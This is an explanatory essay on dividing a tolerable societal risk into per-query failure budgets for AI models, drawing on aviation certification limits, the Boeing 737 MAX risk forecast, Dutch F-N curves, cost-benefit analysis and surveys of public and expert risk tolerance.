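# Dividing an acceptable level of societal risk into per-use failure budgets for AI systems

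## Risk, exposure and failure budgets

A failure budget is the highest probability of failure that an engineer or regulator allows for each unit of a machine's use. For decades, aircraft designers have had to keep the probability of a system failure that could bring down an airliner below about one in a billion per flight hour. Several researchers have now proposed per-use limits for AI models. Such a limit can be calculated by dividing the number of failures considered acceptable in a year by the number of queries the model answers in that year, which might be about a trillion.

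The trillion is close to real traffic. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The news site TechRound calculated that this comes to more than 912 billion a year, which is probably low by now. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, says ChatGPT grew from about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025 to 1.2 billion in November 2026. If today's users write as often as users did in 2025, the yearly count is nearer 1.6 trillion. A round trillion, or 10^12, keeps the sums easy to follow.

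### Rates and totals

*The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), a guide for general readers by Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines risk as "the chance and the consequences taken together". An estimate of risk therefore needs an event, its probability, and some measure of how bad it would be. People often don't separate probability from severity in everyday speech. HSE gives the example of a steeplechaser heading for a high fence, which people call risky mostly because a fall would be nasty, even if a fall is unlikely.

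Risk builds up with exposure, meaning the amount of use. Airlines can count exposure in flights, departures or flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness prefers hours because, in its view, time spent at risk relates best to people's lives. For a chatbot, the natural units are queries or user-years (one person using the system for a year). Agent-hours make more sense for an AI agent, which may work alone for hours on a single instruction. Counting queries would give the same weight to a request for a synonym as to a request that sets an agent working on a company's accounts for a day.

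A rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure, such as one per million queries. A total is the number of failures over a period, such as a thousand a year. The total equals the rate times the exposure, so calculating it requires knowing the amount of use as well as the rate. People are bad at this multiplication. Greenberg (2018), writing for the website Clearer Thinking, points out that an activity's risk grows roughly in proportion to the number of repetitions, while the feeling of danger may not. People then worry too much about doing a risky thing once and too little about doing it many times.

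A failure rate that will be multiplied by a trillion queries a year also has to be an average over the queries people actually send, in the proportions in which they send them. This mix is called the operational distribution. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, repeatedly put the same prompts to a small open model, Gemma 3N, and had an automated judge label every answer. With the model's randomness setting at zero, about 5.5% of the answers failed. Multiplying that rate by a trillion gives 55 billion failures a year, but this is not a valid forecast because Broadwater chose prompts that bear on safety and security. In ordinary use, practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025).

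### Two formulas

Write N for the number of queries in a year and p for the probability that any one of them ends in failure. The expected number of failures is

expected failures = N × p.

"Expected" here means the average over many imagined years with the same N and p. Any single year can come out higher or lower. Broadwater uses this formula to go from test results to deployment.

The other formula gives the chance of at least one failure. A single query goes well with probability 1 − p. If the queries are independent of one another, all N of them go well with probability (1 − p)^N. Whatever is left over is the chance that something goes wrong at least once:

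chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np).

The approximation on the right (where e is about 2.718) holds when p is small and is practically exact for the values that matter here. When N is a trillion, the two formulas give the following results.

| Failure probability per query | Expected failures a year | Average gap between failures | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
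| 10^-6 (one in a million) | 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | practically 100% |
| 10^-9 (one in a billion) | 1,000 | 9 hours | practically 100% |
| 10^-12 (one in a trillion) | 1 | 1 year | 63% |
| 10^-13 | 0.1 | 10 years | 9.5% |
| 10^-14 | 0.01 | 100 years | 1% |

At this scale, a failure rate of one in a billion produces about a thousand failures a year. A rate of one in a trillion produces an average of one failure a year, but about 37% of years would have none, another 37% would have exactly one, and 26% would have two or more.

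Which formula to use depends on the harm. When each failure hurts a few people, as with a wrong dosage or a leaked address, the expected count is more useful, because the chance of at least one failure is about 100%. When a single failure would be intolerable, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one. Holding that chance to 1% a year requires a failure rate of 10^-14, a hundred times stricter than the rate that gives one expected failure. When N × p is well below one, the two formulas nearly agree, as the bottom rows of the table show, so people can use the simple product for both.

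Both formulas treat every query as equally dangerous, but real queries vary widely in risk. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query its own probability of producing a bad answer. The chance of at least one failure is then one minus the product of the chances that each query succeeds, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). They observe that the few queries with the highest probabilities often account for much of the risk. If 999,999 of a million queries are harmless and one has an even chance of producing instructions for a poison, the average failure rate is one in two million, and work on the harmless queries would not improve it.

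The other simplification is to assume that failures are independent. Broadwater treats this as a practical approximation and warns that faults in the shared service can make answers fail together, in which case the error bars come out too narrow. Linked failures don't change the expected count, since averages add up either way, but they do change the chance of at least one failure. Suppose failures still occur at an average rate of one in a trillion but arrive only in batches of a hundred, because a faulty update disables the same safeguard for many users at once. The expected count stays at one a year, so a regulator who looked only at the average could not distinguish this case from independent failures. However, the chance of any failure in a given year drops from 63% to about 1%, and the rare year with failures has a hundred of them.

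### Risk to one person and risk to society

Individual risk is the probability that a particular person comes to harm over a period, usually a year. Societal risk concerns the total harm to a population, and in engineering the term refers especially to accidents that kill many people at once. *Safety Standards*, a TU Delft course text, illustrates the difference with a car that has a one in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. A buyer might well accept that risk, since the average Dutch person's yearly chance of dying in traffic is higher, at about four in 100,000. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, the fault kills one person a century on average, but if it sells 10 million, the fault kills 100 people a year. The public may no longer accept that, although the risk to each driver is the same.

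The same calculation works for a chatbot. In mid-2025, 700 million weekly users sent 2.5 billion messages a day, which is about 3.6 messages per user per day, or 1,300 a year. Suppose, for illustration, that one message in a billion led to the death of the person who sent it. Each user would face a yearly risk of about 1.3 in a million. HSE puts the risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home at about one in a million a year, and few people worry about that. TU Delft gives a range of one in 10,000 to one in a million for yearly limits on individual risk in various fields, so the chatbot would meet most of these limits even though it would kill around 900 people a year.

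A risk that adds little to the national death toll can also be plainly unfair to the few people who bear it. If ten people live beside a chemical plant and each has a one in 100 chance a year of being killed by it, the plant adds an average of only one death a decade to the national figures. TU Delft explains that a limit on individual risk protects particular people from carrying a disproportionate share, while a limit on societal risk restricts large-scale accidents. In the method it describes, engineers work out the acceptable failure probability under each limit, calculate a third from a cost-benefit analysis, and design to the strictest. For a product with a billion users who each run a very small risk, the societal limit will usually be the strictest.

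Differences in consent complicate the comparison. HSE notes that more than 5,000 road deaths a year did not stop people in Britain from using the roads, because each traveller weighs the danger against the benefits of the trip. HSE adds that once society regulates a risk, the people who bear it no longer make that judgement. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has at least chosen to ask, but the target of a fraud that a chatbot helped to write had no such choice and may never have used a chatbot.

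### From a tolerated total to a budget

Run backwards, the first formula turns a total into a budget. If society tolerates T harmful events a year and people send N queries, the budget is T divided by N. A tolerance of 1,000 events over a trillion queries gives one in a billion per query. Most failures do no lasting damage, though, so the calculation needs one more term, c, the probability that a failure leads to the harm in question (the harm conversion factor):

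failure budget = T ÷ (N × c).

If one failure in a thousand causes harm, the failure budget in the example rises from one in a billion to one in a million. Dutch flood engineers make the same correction. An example from TU Delft sets the acceptable risk of death for someone living behind a dike at one in 100,000 a year and conservatively assumes that a flood kills one in ten of the people in its path. The yearly probability of a flood can then be as high as one in 10,000.

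*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety? (2026)* estimates the yearly financial loss from an AI model's copyright violations, starting from its failure rate. It multiplies the share of queries that try to trick the model into such violations by the model's failure rate, the likelihood of legal enforcement, the scale of the platform and the size of a typical loss. A failure rate well below 1% gives a loss of about $10,000 a year. Every factor is a rough power of ten, so the result could easily be off by a factor of ten or more, but the calculation shows where each estimate enters.

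Work on AI already uses the term "failure budget" in a somewhat different sense. *Evaluation Blindness (2026)* defines it as the largest acceptable number of failures per 1,000 requests, weighted by severity, with a critical failure counting as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. The ceiling depends on the risk class of the use, so a system for credit decisions and an internal search tool have different ceilings. It does not depend on the number of requests, so a service with a thousand requests a year and one with a trillion would have the same ceiling if they were in the same class, even though the total number of failures it allows would be very different.

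The weights are also a weakness, since a team could offset one extra critical failure by removing six trivial ones. *RADE (2026)*, a framework for comparing AI systems by cost and risk, prevents this by leaving severe harms out of the sum of costs and setting a separate limit on the probability of each. It treats severe harm as "a budget to respect, not a cost to trade". That looks like the sounder choice for rare and serious harms.

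Every part of the formula, beginning with T, is hard to fill in for a general-purpose AI model. Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that fixing an acceptable failure probability is a value judgement, which a public authority should make before engineers start testing. They also observe that neither the EU's AI Act nor the other major regulatory frameworks specify a number. HSE distinguishes a tolerated risk from an accepted one. Tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of some benefit, while keeping it under review and reducing it where possible.

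The parties then have to agree on how to divide T, which covers harm from all AI systems, among developers, models and kinds of harm. They also have to agree on what p measures, because a wrong date, a rude reply and a working recipe for a nerve agent are all failures, and one probability cannot sensibly cover all three.

Even with an agreed definition, p depends on users as well as the model, because some users want the model to fail and will rephrase a request until it does. N also changes. IT之家 reported that ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users in the 60 days before November 2026. If the failure rate stays constant, total failures rise with use.

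The final step is to check whether the model meets the budget. Jones and colleagues note that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. A model that fails once in a million queries has a 99.9% chance of passing a thousand-query test without failing, but it would fail about a million times in a year of a trillion queries.

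## How aviation arrived at one in a billion per flight hour

In the 1960s, British officials began with an accident rate, which was already a figure per flight hour, and later divided it among the kinds of failure that could bring an aircraft down. The airliner limit looks like a result of the formula T ÷ (N × c), which would divide a tolerable number of crashes by the hours that airliners fly and apply the result to every aircraft. But the number of hours flown played no part in the officials' division, though it does enter the rules in two other places.

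### From one in a million to one in a billion

The officials were writing safety standards for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, gives the history in an appendix to its guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The British authority put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours. It roughly estimated that 10% of those accidents came from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems, so the systems' share was

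10^-6 × 10% = 10^-7 per flight hour.

For Concorde the authority stopped there. All the catastrophic system failures together had to stay under 10^-7, and no single one had a numerical limit of its own. To show compliance, a manufacturer had to analyse every hazard and add up the probabilities, which the authority found onerous and somewhat impractical. When it carried the Concorde standards over into Britain's general requirements, it assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions. A failure condition is a harmful effect on the aircraft or the people in or near it, such as the loss of all flight controls, whatever combination of faults produces it. Each condition received an equal share:

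10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour.

The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), a former association of European regulators, published the same derivation in an older text, also titled *System Design and Analysis*. The JAA was more open about the last step and wrote that it had assumed the figure of 100 "arbitrarily". It did so because nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets a limit on all its systems together until someone has estimated the failure probability of every system. With a fixed share of the limit, the brake engineers can check their own figures without waiting for the autopilot engineers.

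The accident rate was based on historical evidence and the 10% was at least an estimate, but the figure of 100 failure conditions was chosen for convenience, and the result depends on it just as much. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each just inside the limit, would have a total of 3 × 10^-7 per hour, three times what the derivation allows. Many conditions are probably far below the limit, which would reduce the total. The limit stays at 10^-9 however many conditions a design has. The FAA keeps the Concorde values because, in its view, years of service have shown that they give acceptable safety when manufacturers combine them with the other design rules.

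The derivation also contains a value judgement. The JAA thought it reasonable that systems in new aircraft should cause serious accidents no more often than systems in existing aircraft did. It therefore capped the total at the existing rate, rather than starting from a number of deaths that the public would accept.

The American rule on aircraft systems, section 25.1309, requires catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable" but does not contain the one-in-a-billion figure. Its criteria date from 1970, according to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the notice that revised them. The FAA first attached probabilities to the rule's wording in 1982, in guidance that drew on the British requirements. Manufacturers may follow that guidance or propose another way to show that they meet the rule.

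### Stricter limits for worse effects

The one-in-a-billion limit applies only to the worst class of failure condition. The FAA classifies failure conditions by their effects and sets stricter limits for those with worse effects.

| Class | Typical effects | Highest probability per flight hour | Meaning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | No requirement |
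| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 10^-3 | May happen to each aircraft once or more in its life |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 10^-5 | May happen several times across a number of aircraft of the type |
| Hazardous | Overloaded crew, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10^-7 | May happen a few times in the life of all aircraft of the type |
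| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10^-9 | Not expected in the life of all aircraft of the type |

The limits are approximate. Failure data for components are rarely precise, so the FAA may accept a calculated figure up to three times the limit for the two strictest classes. The classes are also broad. A failure that kills two people and one that kills 300 both count as catastrophic and have the same limit, although the expected harm is 150 times as great in the second case.

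Engineers find the failure conditions through a functional hazard assessment. They work out what would happen if each function of the aircraft and its systems stopped or went wrong, regardless of how the hardware performs it. Unexpectedly, failure of the transponder or position lights, which regulations require, may have only minor effects, while failure of the autopilot, which is not always required, can be catastrophic. The method relies on a list of functions that engineers can hope to complete, and nobody has such a list for a general-purpose AI model.

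Few components are reliable enough to reach 10^-9 alone, and testing cannot show that they do, so engineers design systems in which a catastrophe requires more than one fault and multiply the faults' probabilities. The FAA gives the example of a catastrophe that requires two faults, one of which can lie hidden for many flights. If the hidden fault is present one time in 1,000 and the other occurs at a rate of 10^-6 per hour, the combined rate is 10^-9 per hour. If the other fault occurs at 10^-5 per hour, the hidden one may be present only one time in 10,000. Before the 2024 revision, American rules did not prevent the FAA from certifying an aircraft that a hidden fault had left one failure away from catastrophe.

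The multiplication is valid only if the faults are independent. The FAA therefore treats any set of faults that engineers cannot show to be independent as a single failure, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability. This rule is older than the numerical limits and is the reason the Concorde standard had no figure for individual catastrophic conditions. The JAA added that a clean service record, however long, is never enough to prove that a part cannot fail in a particular way. In very unusual cases, regulators may accept that a failure is not a practical possibility, but only if the reasoning is obvious to any experienced person.

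### Where flight hours enter

Engineers compare a failure condition's "average probability per flight hour" with the limit. To calculate it, they predict how many times the condition will occur over the operating life of all aircraft of a type, then divide by the total hours those aircraft will fly.

Engineers usually calculate the probability for one flight of average length and divide it by the flight's length in hours. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, a personal website's critique of the FAA's new guidance, explains that the division is meant to make short-haul and long-haul aircraft comparable, so that one limit can apply to both.

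The number of hours a risk is divided by can decide whether a design passes. Suppose a fault matters only during landing and has a probability of five in a billion per flight, on an aircraft whose average flight lasts ten hours. Dividing by ten gives 5 × 10^-10 per hour, which is within the limit of 10^-9. But for faults confined to one phase of flight, the FAA tells manufacturers to divide by one hour, which gives 5 × 10^-9, and the design fails. MathPages objects that the risk per flight is the same whether it falls in one phase or spreads over all ten hours, and notes that European regulators do not make this exception. The objection seems right if the aim is to compare aircraft by distance flown, but the FAA's rule protects passengers better if they care about the risk of each trip.

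MathPages also shows why the rate at which faults arise is a poor measure when they can go unnoticed. A hidden fault might arise seven times in the life of a fleet, each time leaving an aircraft one failure away from disaster. If mechanics check for it every ten flights, and it lasts ten flights each time, the fleet makes 70 flights in that condition. If they check every 10,000 flights, it could make 70,000, which is a thousand times more dangerous even though the fault arises no more often.

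The other place is the test for "extremely improbable", which requires a manufacturer to show that it does not expect a catastrophic condition to occur in the entire service life of all aircraft of the type. The FAA's broader aim is that no such condition should occur on any airliner covered by the standard, but it certifies one type at a time, so in practice the test applies only to that type's fleet.

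For a large fleet, the "not anticipated" test is stricter than the 10^-9 figure. Suppose 4,800 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 432 million hours in total. A condition with a probability of exactly 10^-9 per hour would be expected to occur 0.43 times, with about a 35% chance of at least one occurrence. If the fleet had 100 such conditions, all at the limit, it would be expected to suffer about 43 catastrophes from system failures. Few manufacturers could honestly call either prospect "not anticipated". In a small fleet with a total of 10 million hours, any given condition at the same limit would have a 1% chance of occurring. The FAA treats the wording as the real requirement and warns that meeting the 10^-9 figure is not sufficient if relevant experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

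### What the number does not cover

The FAA applies the figures only to "statistically controllable" hazards, which in practice are mostly component failures whose frequency engineers can estimate from data. It also states that the figures are not its goals or expectations for accident rates. An airline passenger's risk includes bad weather, mistakes by pilots and mechanics, and many other causes that the 10^-9 limit was never meant to cover.

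For some hazards, regulators do not use probability requirements. Section 25.1309 does not set one for cabin evacuation equipment, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation to determine how likely each situation is. The FAA requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. Similarly, in a 1997 paper on the Boeing 737-700, the FAA told Boeing to protect the flight controls from engine fragments through separation, isolation and redundancy, "not probability calculations" (reprinted in House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020).

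Design analyses do not assign probabilities to crew errors either. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify them. Engineers may assume that the crew will act correctly if the warnings are recognisable and the required actions do not overload the crew. Otherwise, they have to change the design or the task. Both the FAA and the JAA exclude sabotage from the external events that engineers must consider, so the limit offers no model for a product whose users may be trying to make it fail.

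Software is the exclusion that matters most for AI. Engineers can measure how often pumps wear out by observing thousands of them, but a programming mistake is present in every copy from the first day and can cause a failure whenever the right conditions arise. The JAA concluded that it is not feasible to assess the number or kinds of errors that remain in software after development and testing, so its probability methods do not apply directly there. Similarly, under the FAA's definitions, a development mistake may cause a failure but does not count as one.

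For software, manufacturers instead use development assurance, a planned process that aims to give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a system's requirements, design and implementation. Engineers can test a simple system exhaustively, but a complex one may have too many states to test, or states they can't identify. Manufacturers therefore control how developers build the system. Developers must write down all its requirements, including safety requirements that arise from its interactions with other systems. They check that the requirements are complete and correct, verify that the finished design meets them, and confirm that a fault in one part will stay contained.

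The severity classes still apply, but they determine how rigorous the work must be. Software that could cause a catastrophe needs the most demanding process, and software with no effect on safety needs little. An industry standard, DO-178, sets out the process for software, and related documents cover electronic hardware and whole systems. The manufacturer ends up with evidence that the developers did the work properly, but no failure probability for the software.

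A general-purpose AI model fits neither approach well. Its failures come from training, not from wear, so aviation would class them with software errors. But many of them happen often enough for testers to measure, as Broadwater did with Gemma, so a failure rate is more meaningful for a model than for the code in a flight computer. Development assurance would be harder to apply because it depends on a complete set of requirements, and no one can write down in advance how a chatbot should answer every question.

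### The 737 MAX calculation

Regulators do calculate expected crashes over the life of a fleet when a problem appears in aircraft that are already flying. The FAA uses the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), whose best-known result concerns the Boeing 737 MAX.

On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had given the flight computer a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), had responded by pushing the nose down. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to recover if the nose was pushed down this way. The order did not mention MCAS, because the FAA thought an unfamiliar name might confuse crews in an emergency.

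In a risk analysis finished on 3 December, the FAA estimated that leaving MCAS unchanged could lead to more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths, even with the November order in force, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by majority staff of the House committee. The FAA assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a life of 30 years, so its estimate works out to about one crash every two years.

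The FAA's forecast assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond successfully within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). The remaining 1% acts as the harm conversion factor, c, because a false activation of MCAS became a crash only if the crew did not stop it. Fifteen crashes at 1% imply about 1,500 false activations over the life of the fleet. If the FAA had assumed that one crew in ten would fail, and all else had been equal, the forecast would have been 150 crashes.

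There was evidence that 1% was too low. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, and considered the outcome catastrophic. Under FAA guidance, pilots are expected to recognise and react to this kind of problem within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents, but the committee's staff found no evidence that it told the FAA. Before the Lion Air crash, most pilots also did not know that MCAS existed. According to the FAA's design guidance, crew error cannot usefully be quantified, but the forecast of thousands of deaths depended on an estimate of it.

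Converting the forecast into an hourly rate requires an estimate of flying time. At 3,000 hours per aircraft a year, the fleet would fly the same 432 million hours as in the earlier example. The implied rate is

15 ÷ 432,000,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^-8 crashes per flight hour,

or about one per 29 million hours. That is 35 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition, and more than a third of the 10^-7 that the original derivation allowed for all of an aircraft's systems together. If the aircraft flew twice as many hours, the rate would still be 17 times the limit.

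The FAA let the aircraft keep flying. Its review form, reprinted in the committee's hearing record, described the fleet risk as "sufficiently low" for operations to continue until Boeing had changed the software, which the FAA expected by July 2019. The hourly rate behind the estimate of 15 crashes over 30 years helps explain how officials could reach that view. Some 400 aircraft would fly about 700,000 hours in seven months, and at 3.5 × 10^-8 per hour the chance of another crash in that time is about one in 40.

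Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, said that the agency had used the analysis to help decide how quickly to require a fix, according to FlightGlobal (2019). In written answers to the committee, the FAA said that the method is only one of its tools and that it would never accept a risk of further accidents without acting at once. It also said that the pilot order and the redesign had both begun before the analysis was complete. Boeing told FlightGlobal that it had reached consistent conclusions in its own analysis. The FAA's most senior safety official told committee staff that he had not known the details of the December forecast.

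Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft in the five months after the Lion Air crash. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar struggle with the controls, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA completed another analysis on 12 March and grounded the aircraft the next day. In its draft review of the MCAS certification, the FAA had found no breach of its regulations.

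The record suggests that the estimate was wrong, although a one-in-40 event can happen by bad luck. The 737 MAX had been in service for 22 months, and its fleet had grown to 387 aircraft. Even if all 387 had been flying from the start, they would have covered only about 2.1 million hours at 3,000 hours a year. Two crashes in that time is roughly one per million hours, nearly 30 times the rate implied by the FAA's forecast. The actual rate was probably higher, because most of the aircraft had entered service later. The comparison with the forecast is imperfect, since the first crash came before the order to pilots. British officials in the 1960s had started from the same rate, one per million flight hours, for severe accidents of every kind.

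## Setting the total risk society would accept from AI

British officials in the 1960s could count severe airliner accidents and require new aircraft to do no worse. Nobody has a comparable record for AI models, and some of the most feared harms have never happened. Whoever sets T, the tolerated total in the formula T ÷ (N × c), therefore has to borrow a figure from another activity, derive one from costs and benefits, or ask the public.

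### Borrowing a figure

One argument for matching the safety record of an existing activity is that people have had time to react to its risks. If they have neither banned nor abandoned it, they presumably find its balance between safety and other interests reasonable. Economists call this revealed preference. *How safe is safe enough?* (Jongejan, 2008), a Delft thesis on Dutch industrial and flood safety, points out that this method treats existing levels of risk as the levels that ought to exist. Jongejan still finds it useful for spotting outliers and starting a debate.

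Jongejan describes a formula that his supervisor Vrijling and colleagues proposed in 1995, based on accident statistics. An activity's expected deaths per year, E, must satisfy

E + kσ < 100 × β.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the yearly number of deaths and k is a constant, so the rule allows fewer expected deaths from activities that kill in rare, large accidents. The factor β runs from 10 for a danger that people choose for its benefits, such as mountaineering, down to 0.01 for one that others impose on them. At β = 1 the Netherlands would tolerate up to 100 deaths a year, and at 0.01 only one. Risks to a chatbot's users belong near the top of this range and risks to victims of its misuse near the bottom, so the limits for the two groups would differ by a factor of at least 100, even for the same model.

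Revealed preference is a poor guide to whether people accept the largest AI risks. The 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week accept the risk of a wrong answer, but their use doesn't show that they accept a risk of catastrophe, because anyone who stopped using it would face almost the same danger.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the main proposal for setting risk limits for advanced models, reports that most regulators copy a limit from another industry or country. As a result, many cap one person's yearly risk of death at one in a million. Jongejan traces this figure to two researchers on a cancer study who needed a number for "negligible risk" and proposed one in ten million. The US Environmental Protection Agency later chose one in a million instead, and that number spread through American health rules and then around the world. The agreement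 between industries is therefore weak evidence that the number is right.

Figures borrowed from other fields can still show whether a risk is far above what people accept elsewhere. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil risk assessor compares AI with other hazards. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, published the review. Oil and gas companies routinely accept, very roughly, a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a single death from one source. NASA accepts a one-in-270 chance of killing the crew on a mission. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave if the chance of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. The engineer compares these figures with a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction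 from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

The engineer admits that the comparison is loose. The survey figure covers a whole field rather than one project, isn't a yearly rate and ignores the benefits. Even so, 5% spread over a century is about one in 2,000 a year, or five times the yearly risk of one death that a refinery would accept. The weaker part is the 5% itself, which is an opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and that their question also covered permanent "disempowerment" of humanity. A self-selected audience at a Harvard event, asked nearly the same question, gave a median of around 50%.

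### Large accidents and the F-N curve

A yearly death total treats 100 accidents that each kill one person the same as one accident that kills 100. Engineers distinguish them with an F-N curve, which shows, for each number of deaths n, the frequency F of accidents that kill at least n people. The formulas below use a lowercase n because N already stands for queries.

Suppose a chemical plant could have two kinds of accident. One would kill 10 people and has a frequency of four in a million per year, and the other would kill 100 and has a frequency of one in a million per year. The curve is at five in a million for 10 or more deaths, since both kinds count, and at one in a million for 100 or more.

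A regulator then draws a line that the curve must stay below. The Dutch line for hazardous sites is

F ≤ 10^-3 ÷ n² per site per year,

which allows 10 or more deaths at a frequency of 10^-5 and 100 or more at 10^-7. The plant passes at 10 deaths and fails at 100 by a factor of ten, so its operator has to make the larger accident rarer.

Because the Dutch rule divides by n², an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be 100 times rarer. If it divided by n, the accident would have to be only ten times rarer, and each tenfold band of accident size could contribute the same number of expected deaths. Jongejan reports that published criteria typically fall between these two slopes. The usual argument for dividing by n² is that a very large accident damages a community's ability to function, beyond the sum of the deaths. Critics reply that a count of deaths is too crude a measure of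 such damage. The Dutch government has not settled the matter, since its cost-benefit studies of flood defences give every death the same weight however many people die together.

Published limits for accidents that kill 1,000 or more people differ greatly. The two Dutch figures in the table follow from formulas in Jongejan's thesis, and Koessler and colleagues report the British and Swiss ones.

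| Activity | Yearly frequency for 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|
| Dutch hazardous sites, per site | At most 10^-9 |
| Dutch transport of hazardous materials, per kilometre | At most 10^-8 |
| British transport of dangerous substances | Unacceptable above 10^-4, acceptable below 10^-6 |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | Unacceptable above 10^-9, acceptable below 10^-11 |

An AI regulator who copied Switzerland would be 100,000 times stricter than one who copied Britain. The Dutch nuclear authority's limit, 10^-5 ÷ N² for accidents that kill 10 × N people, is written differently from the limit for hazardous sites but is equivalent to it.

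The slope matters even more for the disasters people fear from AI. For an event that kills a million people, the Dutch line would allow a frequency of 10^-15 a year. A line with the same starting point and the gentler slope would allow 10^-9, a million times more. The Dutch first drew their line for filling stations that sell liquefied gas, so it may mean little at this scale.

Expert estimates are far above either figure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 specialists on 24 kinds of AI risk. On current trends, the experts gave 18 of the 24 a greater than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years (MIT Sloan, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*, 2026). Even with cost-effective safeguards, five stayed above 10%. A 10% chance over five years is about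 2% a year, which is 20 million times 10^-9. This comparison overstates the gap because the estimates cover all AI rather than one site, and because the definition of a catastrophe included losses of over $100 billion, which the costliest hurricanes have exceeded. Corrections for these differences would have to be very large to remove a factor of 20 million.

### Costs, benefits and public opinion

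Cost-benefit analysis sets the tolerated risk by weighing the cost of reducing risk against the losses avoided, rather than starting from a tolerable number of deaths. After a flood killed 1,835 people in the Netherlands in 1953, a government committee set standards for the dikes by minimising the sum of the money spent on them and the expected losses from future floods. Raising a dike is worthwhile until the next euro spent saves less than a euro of expected loss, and the tolerated risk is the risk that remains at that point.

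The result depends on what the analyst thinks a life is worth and how heavily to discount the future. Jongejan compared five Dutch studies on health and safety and found discount rates from 1% to 7%. One study valued a traffic death at €7.1 million, while another valued a lost year of healthy life at €10,000, €20,000 or €70,000.

The benefits of AI are even harder to price. Shipping regulators estimated aviation's benefit per death, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue would miss much of what AI might bring, such as basic scientific advances. They nevertheless suspect that AI may need a cost-benefit analysis, because its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry.

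Surveys could measure directly what people will accept. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a poll in which 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. It gives aviation's record as a one-in-30-million risk of death per flight and about 150 deaths a year. These two figures imply different limits for AI. If each query carried the same risk as one flight, a trillion queries a year would kill about 33,000 people. Limiting AI to 150 deaths a year would require a risk per query of at most 1.5 × 10^-10, which is about 220 times stricter. The respondents probably did not consider either calculation.

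Noetel's factor of 4,000 also calls for caution. He illustrates it with five Dreamliners crashing every day, but no AI disaster on that scale is happening now. The figure appears to average a small chance of an enormous catastrophe over many years, so it hides the difference between frequent small accidents and rare catastrophes, which an F-N curve is meant to show.

The poll's questions about trade-offs are more useful. Half of respondents would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. About 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would accept a delay of 50 years. These answers suggest that 1% is too high for many people. They do not show whether 0.5% would be low enough, or one in a million, and few people intuitively grasp the difference. Other polls measure how much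 people fear AI rather than how much risk they would accept. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) found that 25% of Australians saw a risk of human extinction from AI within 20 years, up from 20% in 2023.

### Risk thresholds for AI developers

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI want companies to write down in advance the likelihood and severity of harm they will accept. They call this limit a risk threshold. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

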